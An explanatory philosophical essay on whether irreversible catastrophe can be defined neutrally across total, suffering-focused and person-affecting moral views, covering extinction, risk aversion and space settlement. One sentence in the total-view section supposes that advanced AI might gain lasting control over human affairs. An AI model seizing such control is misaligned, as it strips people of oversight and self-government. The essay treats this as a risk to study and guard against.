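# Can a definition of irreversible catastrophe be neutral among moral views?

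## What "irreversible", "catastrophic" and "neutral" mean

Some outcomes are irreversible. An extinct species does not come back, and a civilisation that collapses far enough may never recover. People who want to forbid the worst of these outcomes through law, treaty or shared moral rules must first decide which are catastrophes, and they disagree because they hold different moral theories. Philosophers often use "existential catastrophe" to mean premature human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value, though they disagree about the exact definition. The question is whether anyone can define irreversible catastrophe without taking sides among moral theories.

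A simple case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose everyone alive agrees, freely and after long thought, to have no more children. Nobody kills anyone or forces anyone to comply. The last generation lives comfortably and dies of old age, and after about 120 years no humans are left.

On the total view, a world with more total well-being is better, no matter who has it. If most future lives would have been good, this quiet ending deprives the world of the well-being of everyone who would have followed. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick therefore thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.

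Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering strong or absolute priority over creating happiness. Someone who holds such a view may well consider the outcome an improvement, because the pact also prevents all future human illness, bereavement and war.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. The pact harms nobody who exists, and people who are never created cannot be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who reasoned similarly, concluded that humanity has no duty to perpetuate itself.

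Three people could hold these views and agree on every fact about the pact. Some other disagreements depend on facts. For example, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some writers think early human extinction would be a net good even on the total view, because of what humans do to other animals.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state of there being no more humans. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death but feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both.

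If an engineered virus killed everyone in a week, instead of humanity ending through the pact, going extinct would involve more than eight billion early deaths, with all their terror and pain. Holders of all three views can count that as dreadful. Being extinct would be the same in both cases, so the disagreement over the pact is about being extinct. That disagreement remains in the virus case, since someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering might still think that the later absence of suffering outweighs the horror of the week.

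In a real pact, the last generation might live without hope or younger company. David Benatar, who defends voluntary extinction, thinks this could justify creating a few more people to ease the end. The story leaves out these problems to separate the state of extinction from the process of dying out.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The pact becomes irreversible gradually. After ten years, people could change their minds with almost no sacrifice. After fifty, hardly anyone could still bear a child, and a return would depend on frozen embryos and on old people willing to raise infants. After 120 years, nobody would be left to try. Irreversibility comes in degrees, depending on how likely a return is and how much sacrifice it would require.

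Let R(c, t) be the probability that the world returns to its earlier condition within time t if people are willing to make an effort of up to c. R never falls as c or t grows. An outcome is strictly irreversible if R stays at or near zero for every possible effort over the whole future. Writers who use the word more loosely assume a smaller c or a shorter t, often without saying so.

Environmental scientists have the most practice with the looser uses. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examines 91 papers that make substantial use of "irreversible" or "reversible" and finds that 74.7% of them give no definition. It separates a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on some chosen time scale, from a categorical one, in which no return is possible, as with the extinction of a species.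 The latest glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the relative sense: a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The glossary leaves open whose interest sets the time scale, which can determine whether a change counts as irreversible. Two influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of under 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000. A melted ice sheet may grow back on geological time scales, but species that go extinct in the meantime will not return.

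Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if something can but "it is not enough". Measurement can hardly settle how much restoration is enough.

Setting c and t to their maximum values removes those choices, but it also makes it uncertain whether an event qualifies. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes control of the whole world and looks likely to keep it for good. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but could not know that the regime would last. If the definition depends on what actually happens, there is some chance that the takeover was not one. Anyone who wants to prevent such an event has to go by probabilities.

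Whether a catastrophe is irreversible also depends on what counts as recovery. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth fifty million years later, someone who cares about intelligent life as such might say the world had recovered, but someone who cares about humanity would not.

### Why the weight falls on "catastrophic"

Even a precise measure of irreversibility would not show which changes are catastrophes. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis one afternoon instead of working, that afternoon of work is lost forever. Every death is also irreversible. Some irreversible changes are welcome. Few people would call the eradication of smallpox a catastrophe just because it might be permanent.

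Not acting can be irreversible too. Sunstein's other example is a project to drill for oil in Alaska. If a government delays it for five years, people irreversibly lose the use of that oil during those years. Likewise, a century-long ban on settling space would mean irreversibly losing a century of settlement. A rule against irreversible choices, taken literally, would forbid both settling space and staying on Earth.

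Sunstein thinks that people who stress irreversibility usually have something narrower in mind. Sometimes they mean option value, the extra value of a choice that lets people make a later decision with better information, which he thinks fits climate change. Other times they mean that the lost good is different in kind from other goods, though not infinitely valuable, which he thinks fits the extinction of species. Saying that a good is different in kind is plainly a judgment about what is valuable. Option value also depends on such a judgment, though less obviously, because keeping an option open is valuable only if the option might turn out to be worth having.

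Part of the confusion comes from the word "irreversible" itself. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. For a physicist, irreversibility is a neutral property of most processes. In environmental research, Buhr and colleagues argue, it has become what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. They found a warning in 38.1% of 319 papers that used the word only in passing. In such papers, the word conveys both that a change is permanent and that it is bad.

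The two terms are clearer if kept separate. "Irreversible" can describe how likely and how difficult a return would be, which is a factual question even when it is hard to answer, and "catastrophic" can openly express the value judgment. The three views then disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic, including outcomes other than extinction.

People with different moral views disagree, for example, about settling space. On the total view, settlement would be an enormous gain if the settlers' lives were good. Suffering-focused thinkers worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth, and more inhabited worlds would mean more places where such suffering could occur. A person-affecting thinker asks how settlement would affect people who will exist whether or not it happens.

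People with different moral views also disagree about the creation of new kinds of beings, such as genetically altered descendants or sentient machines. Greaves holds that replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if the successors are also intelligent and sentient. On a person-affecting view, it matters what happened to the people who were replaced, and on a suffering-focused view, it matters how much the successors can suffer.

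Greaves expects that even people who do not think extinction is very bad will count some other outcomes as catastrophes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover.

### Three senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have mostly argued about neutrality in states whose citizens disagree about how to live, but their distinctions carry over fairly well. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Alan Patten describes policy-making as a sequence in which a state has certain intentions, adopts a policy, and can expect the policy to have certain effects. One can ask for neutrality in the intentions, the policy or the expected effects. A definition or a rule also has a text, whose words may or may not be neutral.

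A definition is neutral in wording if it uses no value terms, as in "the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*". "The loss of a worthwhile future" is not neutral in wording because "worthwhile" is a value term. A definition or rule is neutral in justification if each view can accept the reasons for it, and neutral in effect if its results favour no view.

A treaty with one article might forbid anyone to launch a crewed vessel beyond the solar system. The article contains no value word, so its wording is neutral. If the signatories adopt it because they believe a settled galaxy would be full of misery, the justification is not neutral, since someone who holds the total view has no reason to accept that forecast or the weight it gives to misery. If they adopt it because any ship fast enough to reach another star could also destroy a city, people with any of the three moral views can accept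 the reason. Either way, the effect is not neutral, because the total utilitarian loses almost everything she hoped for, while the suffering-focused thinker has one less thing to fear.

Patten makes the same point with a worldly example. Legislators who don't know whether a religion is true might still make it the official one, because they think citizens will respect the state's authority more if the state is associated with the majority's faith. Their reason involves no judgment about the religion's worth, but the result is still an established church, which most people would regard as a standard example of a state that is not neutral.

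Demanding neutrality in effect instead would be too strict, because almost no policy would pass. Patten notes that even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive than it would be under a regime that locked people into them, and liberals do not think they owe those ways of life compensation. Irreversible outcomes make the problem worse, because having no rule also has effects. If the treaty lapses, settlement may go ahead, which would be a loss for the suffering-focused thinker.

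The childless pact also makes effects hard to measure. Patten distinguishes two ways a conception of the good can succeed: by having many adherents and by being easy to realise. Once everyone has died, no moral view has any adherents, but the person who thought human life should end has fully realised her aim.

Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever the results. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. This works where people can pursue their aims side by side. But humanity either dies out or does not, so no one can accommodate both those who want it to survive and those who want it to die out.

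Patten calls his version of neutrality "downstream", meaning that a state can be neutral for reasons that are themselves partisan. The United States, for example, might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Patten's own reason for neutrality is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the conceptions they hold, so the state owes no neutrality to conceptions hostile to others having the same opportunity. By parallel reasoning, someone who seeks fair terms among the three views owes no accommodation to a group that wants to kill everyone.

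### Judging outcomes and prohibiting acts

The dispute so far has been about axiology, the theory of which states of the world are better than others. A prohibition threatens people with force, or at least with blame, if they act in a certain way, so political philosophers demand more justification for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, coercion is the standard object of public justification, the practice of giving reasons that the people under a rule can accept. Two neighbours who disagree about whether the world would be better without humans don't have to justify their beliefs to each other, but if one of them wants the police to enforce her belief, she has to justify it.

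People can agree on a prohibition without agreeing on whether the outcome is bad, and vice versa. A total utilitarian and a person-affecting thinker disagree about whether being extinct is bad, but both can support a ban on releasing the virus. Two people who both think the childless pact is a disaster may disagree about forbidding it, because enforcement would mean compelling people to have children.

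John Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) gives the standard account of how people with opposed doctrines can support the same rules. In an overlapping consensus, each party affirms the rules for moral reasons drawn from its own doctrine. Rawls calls this consensus "moral both in its object and grounds". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* uses religious freedom as an example. The Second Vatican Council endorsed it in 1965 because of the dignity of the human person, which it held to be known through revelation and reason. A Muslim or an atheist can endorse the same freedom without accepting that justification.

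Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Advocates and opponents of space settlement might sign the one-article treaty at a time when nobody can build the ships. If the advocates signed only because they had nothing to lose, they will leave once they have a shipyard. If they signed because they thought it wrong to build something that could destroy cities, having a shipyard would make no difference. In ordinary politics, the losers of a broken truce may recover at the next election or in the next generation. But when a truce guards against an irreversible outcome, a single violation is enough to cause it.

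Rawls would not accept utilitarianism, suffering-focused views or person-affecting views as the public basis of the rules. He classes utilitarianism as a general and comprehensive doctrine, one that applies to every subject from personal conduct to the law of nations, and he thinks only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society agreed on such a doctrine. The same reasoning covers the other two views when their holders apply them as widely. People can still draw on their own view for reasons to support a rule whose public defence relies on none of the three.

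Rawls grants that an overlapping consensus is often plainly impossible until firmly held beliefs change. He also framed the idea for the main institutions of a single constitutional democracy, with a shared tradition of democratic thought to draw on, and left its extension to relations between states for later. A ban on acts that could end humanity would have to bind people everywhere, including in countries with no such tradition.

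## The total view: the catastrophe is the future that is lost

Of the three views, total utilitarianism has the simplest account of catastrophe. Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, and they consider an outcome catastrophic if it permanently makes that sum far smaller than it would otherwise have been.

On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of X(w) × w over every level w, where X(w) is the number of people whose lifetime well-being is w. Lives worth living count as positive, and lives worse than nothing count as negative. In his *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick expressed the same total as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. He thought a population should grow until this product is highest, provided the extra people are happy on the whole, whereas economists who followed Thomas Malthus often assumed that it should stop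 growing where average happiness is highest. For example, ten billion people with a well-being of 8 each have a total of 80 billion. If two billion more people would lower the average to 7, the total would rise to 84 billion, and Sidgwick would favour the larger population.

The formula does not depend on who the people are or when they live. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend ignoring when people live by comparing saving one person from torture in ten years with saving two in a hundred years. They think it clear that one should save the two. People reasonably prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years, but only because they expect to be richer by then, and that reason does not apply to pain.

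Sidgwick's remark about universal childlessness comes from a discussion of celibacy in *Methods of Ethics*. He noticed that common sense permits celibacy only because nobody fears that too many people will choose it. Each member of the childless pact therefore does something that would be harmless if only a few people did it, because other people's descendants would still fill the future, but that leaves no descendants at all when everyone does it.

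### Counting the people who never live

Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known illustration on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would agree that the 99% war is worse than peace and that extinction is worse still, and he asked which gap is larger. The gap between peace and the 99% war is larger in number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, that war kills 7.92 billion, and the war of extinction kills only 80 million more. But Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was vastly greater.

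Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports ten billion people at a time. With peace, there would then be 10^19 years of human life. After a war that kills 99% of people, the survivors would take at most a thousand years to rebuild the population, so just under 8 trillion years of life would be lost. Extinction would lose more than a million times as much, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

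The astronomer Carl Sagan published a similar calculation a year before Parfit's book. He and his colleagues had found that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) was answering people who thought that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, roughly how long a successful species lasts. That future spans 100,000 lifetimes, so his total of 500 trillion people still to come implies a population of about five billion.

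If a war today killed all eight billion people, then for each person who died, 62,500 others would never exist. The difference in years of life is even larger, because the dead would already have had part of their lives. If they would have lived another fifty years on average, they lose 400 billion years in total, whereas the people who never exist would have lived 50,000 trillion, which is 125,000 times as many. Even if a total utilitarian counted a violent death as being as bad as the loss of a hundred whole lives, the missing lives would outweigh the killing by 625 to one.

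Sagan offered this number in case people had to measure extinction numerically, but he also listed other things that would be lost, including culture, science and the significance of ancestors who contributed to their descendants' future. He counted people without asking how well they would live, so total utilitarians have to multiply his figure by those people's average well-being.

Nobody knows that humanity will last ten million years, so Greaves and colleagues work with expected numbers. They assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century, which still gives an expected 100 trillion future people. They then compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is such a hole, because humans are very unlikely to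 evolve again. Survival also tends to last, though less reliably. A small change in the odds of ending up in one lasting state rather than another therefore has a large expected effect if the two differ greatly in value. Greaves and colleagues refer readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 article on preventing existential risk for the fuller version of this argument.

Their example is a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids. By one estimate, it would halve the chance that an asteroid causes extinction this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion people gives an expected 50 million lives saved, at $400 each. Almost all of those lives are of people who do not exist yet, and anyone who leaves them out would find the system far less attractive.

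### Which events count

On the total view, the value of the future consists of well-being, so an event is a catastrophe if it permanently removes most of the well-being the future would otherwise have contained. How much counts as "most" is a separate choice.

Most people would find this criterion's results strange. The childless pact and the engineered virus are almost equally bad, although the virus kills eight billion people and the pact kills nobody. Parfit's 99% war does not qualify if the survivors recover, because it removes less than a millionth of the future. Total utilitarians can still regard the war as one of the worst things that could happen to the people alive, but they can't call it an irreversible catastrophe under this criterion.

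On the total view, a happy civilisation that stays small qualifies as a catastrophe. Suppose humanity settles permanently at 100 million people instead of ten billion. They have good health, pleasant work and no wars, and live about as well as people in the larger civilisation would have. If this future lasts just as long, it contains 1% of the well-being, so it loses 99% of what extinction would lose, even though nobody in it suffers. Each inhabitant would need a hundred times as much well-being to make up the difference. For the same reason, a permanent decision not to settle space could be a catastrophe, while the replacement of humans by equally happy successors would not be.

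Ranking worlds by their sum leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Some philosophers avoid this by setting a critical level, usually above zero, and counting only the amount by which each life exceeds it. If the critical level is 2, a person with a well-being of 3 adds 1 to the value of the world, and a person with a well-being of 1 subtracts 1. Extinction could then be an improvement if most future people would live just below the critical level, even though those people would be glad to be alive.

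### What the verdict on extinction assumes

Sidgwick's proviso that the extra people be happy on the whole applies to the entire future. If the average future life is even slightly worse than nothing, multiplying it by 500 trillion gives an enormous negative number, and a total utilitarian should welcome the childless pact. Greaves and colleagues admit that someone who expects future lives to be bad overall might conclude that extinction is the lesser evil. They still think such a person should work on the far future, since extinction is only one of the lasting states that people today can make more or less likely. For example, advanced artificial intelligence might gain lasting control over human affairs, and a pessimist has as much reason as an optimist to care about its values.

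The argument also depends on the future being long. If humanity faced a steady 10% risk of extinction in every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average. At ten billion people per century, that makes 100 billion future people, 5,000 times fewer than Sagan's figure. Preventing one extinction would then achieve much less, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) reports practical advice that follows from an argument of this kind, which is that people who want to give existential risk priority should stop trying to convince others that the risk is already high, because that helps their opponents.

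Even an optimist about both matters is relying on probabilities. A total utilitarian who is sure that a long happy future would be the best outcome must still decide how much risk of a terrible one to accept in pursuit of it.

### Should a risk-averse total utilitarian prefer an early end?

Pettigrew's paper is about this choice. He addresses longtermists, who believe people should devote much of their effort to making the far future long and good, and he grants them the total view for the sake of argument. He imagines four futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live superbly for a billion years, which he values at 10^19 units. In the long miserable future, equally many people live in unremitting pain, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy, which he values at −10^19. The other two are a middling future worth 10^13 and an extinction within the century worth a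 million. He sets the chance of the happy future at one in a million, the miserable one at one in a billion, and extinction at one in a thousand, and gives the middling future the remaining probability.

In Pettigrew's example, a donor can give to a fund that works for a long happy future, give to a fund that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, or do nothing. His crucial assumption is that trying to secure a long happy future may lead to a long miserable one instead, so he supposes that a gift to the first fund raises the chance of the happy future by three in ten billion and the chance of the miserable future by one in ten billion.

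Longtermists usually reason with expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. On that theory, the gift's expected gain from the happy future is about three billion units and its expected loss from the miserable one is about one billion, so the gift is worth making.

Pettigrew thinks expected utility theory is the wrong theory of rational choice. His example is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The risky reserve offers 50 species on average, but choosing the 49 seems rational. He prefers a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which people also have an attitude to risk, represented by a function R that rises from 0 to 1. The weight of an outcome is R(the probability of doing at least that well) minus R(the probability of doing better). If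 R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R is convex, as in R(p) = p^1.5, the worst outcomes get more weight than their probability and the best ones get less. With this function, the birdwatcher values the gamble at 100 × R(0.5), or about 35 species, so she takes the certain 49.

The function shrinks the happy future's chance of one in a million to a weight of one in a billion, and increases the miserable future's weight by half. The same gift to the happy fund now gains about 4.5 million units and loses about 1.5 billion, so doing nothing is better. Giving to the peaceful end is better still, because it makes the miserable future less likely. Pettigrew reports this ranking for every exponent above 1.5.

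So far this applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example of eight climbers roped together. Their leader must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent without asking the others. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people making a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious among them. Most people today seem to be risk-averse, and their descendants probably will be too. If so, even donors who are not risk-averse should choose cautiously on their behalf.

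Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), he says many readers will take the result as a refutation of the longtermists' assumptions, and he remains agnostic. The abstract of the published article describes it as Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism.

One way to resist the argument is to hold that great art and science add value to the happy future beyond the pleasure people take in them, while nothing in the miserable future adds as much extra badness. If this extra value is large enough, even a cautious donor would support the happy fund. Pettigrew finds the move a little ad hoc, since its main attraction is that it avoids an unwelcome conclusion. He also recognises that the numbers could be changed in the opposite direction. If the worst pain is worse than the greatest happiness is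 good, expected utility theory alone might favour the peaceful end.

Another way is to reject Buchak's theory. Suppose the birdwatcher chooses on each of two successive days between a certain 49 species and a gamble, and whenever one gamble fails the other succeeds. If she takes the 49 both times, she sees 98 species, but if she gambles both times, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, she will plan for the pair and take the 100. If she doesn't know, her worse result proves little, because people who follow expected utility theory can also make a losing pair of bets when their evidence changes in between.

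*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) objects to the extension to everyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless one is their elected representative or legal proxy. Many people share the intuition that the climbers' leader should turn back, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty to avoid significant risks of unconsented harm explains it more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. The duty also fits the intuition that a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

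They add that a choice about the future can change which attitudes exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now who will grow up cautious and has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and is certain of a satisfactory life. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited, and if she waits, the bold child's attitude implies that she should not have. The rule therefore condemns either choice. Almost any decision about the far future affects who will live in it, so this difficulty is not limited to unusual cases.

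Their remaining objection is that even a very risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. She could work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes happy and middling futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. Universal voluntary childlessness is also extremely unlikely, and the realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as wars or runaway climate change, could leave survivors with the miserable future she was trying to avoid.

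This is a strong objection to the donor's advice, but it does not refute all of Pettigrew's point. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that an earlier extinction might be better than a later one if those were the only options. Two total utilitarians can therefore agree on the value of every possible future and still disagree about whether a rising chance of early extinction is bad news. Anyone who drafts a prohibition has to act before the outcome is known, so holders of the total view must also agree on how much weight to give the worst case before they can settle what to forbid.

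### Worlds whose value is not a sum

Total utilitarians also assume that value adds up without limit, so that the last trillion lives matter as much as the first. Many philosophers deny this. Average utilitarians rank worlds by average well-being. On variable value views, extra lives matter less as the population grows. On either approach, the loss of enormously many future lives does not seem to imply an enormously great loss of value.

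Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, illustrate the disagreement with ten billion people who each have a well-being of 1. One option raises everyone to 2, and another adds new people at 1.5. Total utilitarians choose the second option if it adds enough people. Average utilitarians always choose the first, because the second leaves the average below 1.5.

But the average has to include everyone, and the choice doesn't affect most individuals in the universe, including past humans and animals and perhaps distant aliens. Call the number of unaffected individuals N and their average well-being c. Adding n people with well-being w raises that average by n(w − c)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so doubling the number of new people nearly doubles the gain. In a large enough world, an average utilitarian therefore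 ranks options the same way as someone with a critical level of c. Tarsney and Thomas prove this, and prove a similar result for variable value views.

Their formula shows how large the background must be in a particular case. Suppose the second option adds 100 billion people with a well-being of 1.5, and the background has an average well-being of zero. Without any background, helping the existing people gives an average of 2, while adding the new people gives about 1.45. With a background of just over 4.3 billion individuals, the average utilitarian chooses to add the new people instead. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than the whole population that people today could ever affect.

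If they are right, someone can reject the sum formula and still think that extinction would be an immense loss. Their conclusion is tentative, especially for variable value views, and it depends on two disputable claims, that people should consider individuals they cannot affect and that animals count as much towards population size as humans do. The average well-being of the background matters too. If it were 1.8, adding people at 1.5 would make the world worse. If most animals in Earth's history had lives worse than nothing, c might be negative, and an average utilitarian could then approve of adding slightly miserable people. Whether she should consider extinction a catastrophe would depend on how well past animals such as trilobites and dinosaurs lived, which nobody is likely to find out.

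An infinite universe causes trouble for the total view. Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value, risk-neutral total utilitarianism seems to imply that no available action is better than any other. The sum is infinite whether or not 500 trillion happy lives are added to it.

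## Suffering-focused views: the catastrophe is suffering on an enormous scale

Total utilitarians think happiness can make up for suffering, so they can call a future good even if a minority fares terribly in it. People with suffering-focused views deny this, or think it takes far more happiness to make up for the suffering. The irreversible outcome they fear most is that enormous numbers of beings go on suffering and nobody can stop it. Most of them think an empty universe would be far better.

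### The family

The strictest view in the family is negative utilitarianism. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, turns these remarks into a rule that an outcome is worse if it contains more total suffering. Happiness doesn't count, except perhaps to break a tie. Popper later rejected this reading, and Mogensen thinks few philosophers now take the theory seriously.

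Some philosophers have come close to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* mentions Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who counted themselves members of "the negative utilitarian family". Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none of them a satisfactory basis for a theory of benevolence, although he thought two preference-based versions deserved more study.

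Suppose someone could create an island community of 1,000 people, of whom 999 would be very happy and one would be as miserable as each of the others is happy. A strict negative utilitarian would leave the island empty, even if the one person's only suffering were an occasional headache. Other people give suffering more weight than happiness but still count both. If they count suffering 100 times as much, the community is worth creating, by 999 to 100, but not if they count it 1,000 times as much. Still others think happiness can outweigh ordinary misery, but that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold of severity.

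In a 2018 essay on the practical consequences of these views, Lukas Gloor guesses that giving suffering a weight of 100, or perhaps 1,000, is enough to make preventing it someone's main practical aim. He adds that there is no uniquely correct way to measure happiness against suffering, and that future beings might have experiences far better or far worse than any people know today.

Tranquilism, which Gloor has also defended, holds that no experience is better than neutral. An experience is bad if the person having it wants it to change, and calm contentment is as good as ecstasy. Simon Knutsson (2019) reaches a similar position in *The world destruction argument*. Examining his own experiences, he finds none that he would call better than neutral. Even after a major accomplishment, he says, he mostly felt relief. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently, but thinks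 the disagreement may come down to how people label them. A total utilitarian who remembers being overjoyed is unlikely to accept that explanation.

Benatar thinks that if someone is never born, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Mogensen illustrates this with Csaba, whose life would have a blissful period at welfare level 5 and a mildly unpleasant one at −1. On this view, the unpleasant period makes Csaba's life worse for him than never existing, while the blissful period does not make it better. Csaba would therefore be better off never being born, as would anyone whose life will contain any pain. Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings.

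Mogensen thinks the argument is flawed. One way to resist it is to consider a third possible life, in which Csaba has two mildly pleasant periods, at 1 each. This life contains no pain, so by Benatar's reasoning it is no worse than never existing. But the life of 5 and −1 seems better for Csaba than the life of 1 and 1. If it is, then it can't be worse than never existing, despite the pain in it. Benatar would have to deny one of these comparisons.

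### Risking some people's suffering for other people's benefit

Someone can object to risking extreme suffering without holding any of these theories of value. Knutsson's later paper, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), draws on the ethics of risk, which asks when one person may expose another to danger. A driver who speeds to hospital with a badly injured passenger slightly raises the danger to pedestrians. Speeding seems right if it is likely to save the passenger from chronic pain, but it would be wrong to drive like that only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

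The second driver is taking a risk for what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that does not reduce anything bad. He thinks such a risk is worse if the people in danger have not consented, if somebody else stands to gain, and if the person deciding is among those who gain. He finds all three features in attempts to fill space with happy lives. Future beings cannot consent. A terrible future and a wonderful one would also unfold so differently that they would probably contain different individuals, so those who suffered in the first would never have had a chance at the happiness used to justify the risk.

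Knutsson thinks that failing to create happy beings is no disaster, just as it is no disaster that a lifeless planet stays lifeless. He judges extinction by the number of deaths, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the fact that nobody is left adds nothing. He thinks anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of future happiness should choose measures, such as preventing great wars, that do not raise the risk of large-scale suffering.

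A strict ban on imposing risks for pure benefits might forbid ordinary parenthood, since every child faces some risk of agony and cannot agree to be born. Knutsson claims only that such risks need more justification than the fact that others would gain more than the victims would lose, and he leaves open how much more. Parents can also point to harms that children prevent, such as loneliness and neglect in old age. Someone who wants to settle a distant galaxy would find it harder to name a harm that doing so would relieve.

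### Four futures

Gloor compares four futures of equal length. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues as it is, with poverty, disease and factory farms, and nobody settles space. In "astronomical suffering", settlers or their creations fill space with beings who have little or no happiness, 90% of whom suffer moderately and 10% severely or unbearably. The "small paradise" is confined to Earth, and everyone there is always happy. The "astronomical paradise" is the same but spans many galaxies.

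For illustration, suppose Earth holds ten billion sentient beings and a settled universe holds a billion times as many. Under business as usual, each being has 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Moderate suffering is also 3 units per being, severe suffering is 10, and each being in a paradise has 10 units of happiness. The table includes a fifth future, in which 99% of the beings in a settled universe live in paradise and 1% suffer severely.

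| Future | Total view | Suffering counts 100 times | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | −3.7 × 10^19 | −3.7 × 10^21 | −3.7 × 10^19 |
| Business as usual | 2 × 10^10 | −2.95 × 10^12 | −3 × 10^10 |
| Small paradise | 10^11 | 10^11 | 0 |
| Astronomical paradise | 10^20 | 10^20 | 0 |
| 99% happy, 1% miserable | 9.8 × 10^19 | −10^18 | −10^18 |

A total utilitarian and a suffering-focused thinker agree that astronomical suffering is the worst of Gloor's four futures, but they disagree about where the largest gap in value is. The total utilitarian places it between the small paradise and the astronomical one, since a perfect world confined to Earth is almost as far from the best outcome as the present world is. The suffering-focused thinker places it between astronomical suffering and the other three futures, and thinks that replacing today's world with a small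 paradise hardly matters by comparison.

This affects what people should work on. In an example with invented numbers, Gloor supposes that 10% of possible futures are business as usual and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. Turning all the business-as-usual futures into paradises would reduce expected suffering by 3 billion units. Lowering the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would reduce it by over 100 million times as much.

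The two camps disagree most about the fifth future. On the total view, it is worth 98% as much as a perfect paradise, and anyone who prevented it would be responsible for an enormous loss. Yet it contains 10^17 beings in severe suffering, and over 30 million times as much suffering as business as usual. Someone who counts suffering 99 times as heavily as happiness would be indifferent between this future and an empty one, and anyone who gives suffering more weight would choose the empty one. Both sides would help the 1% who suffer if they could do so without losing the rest.

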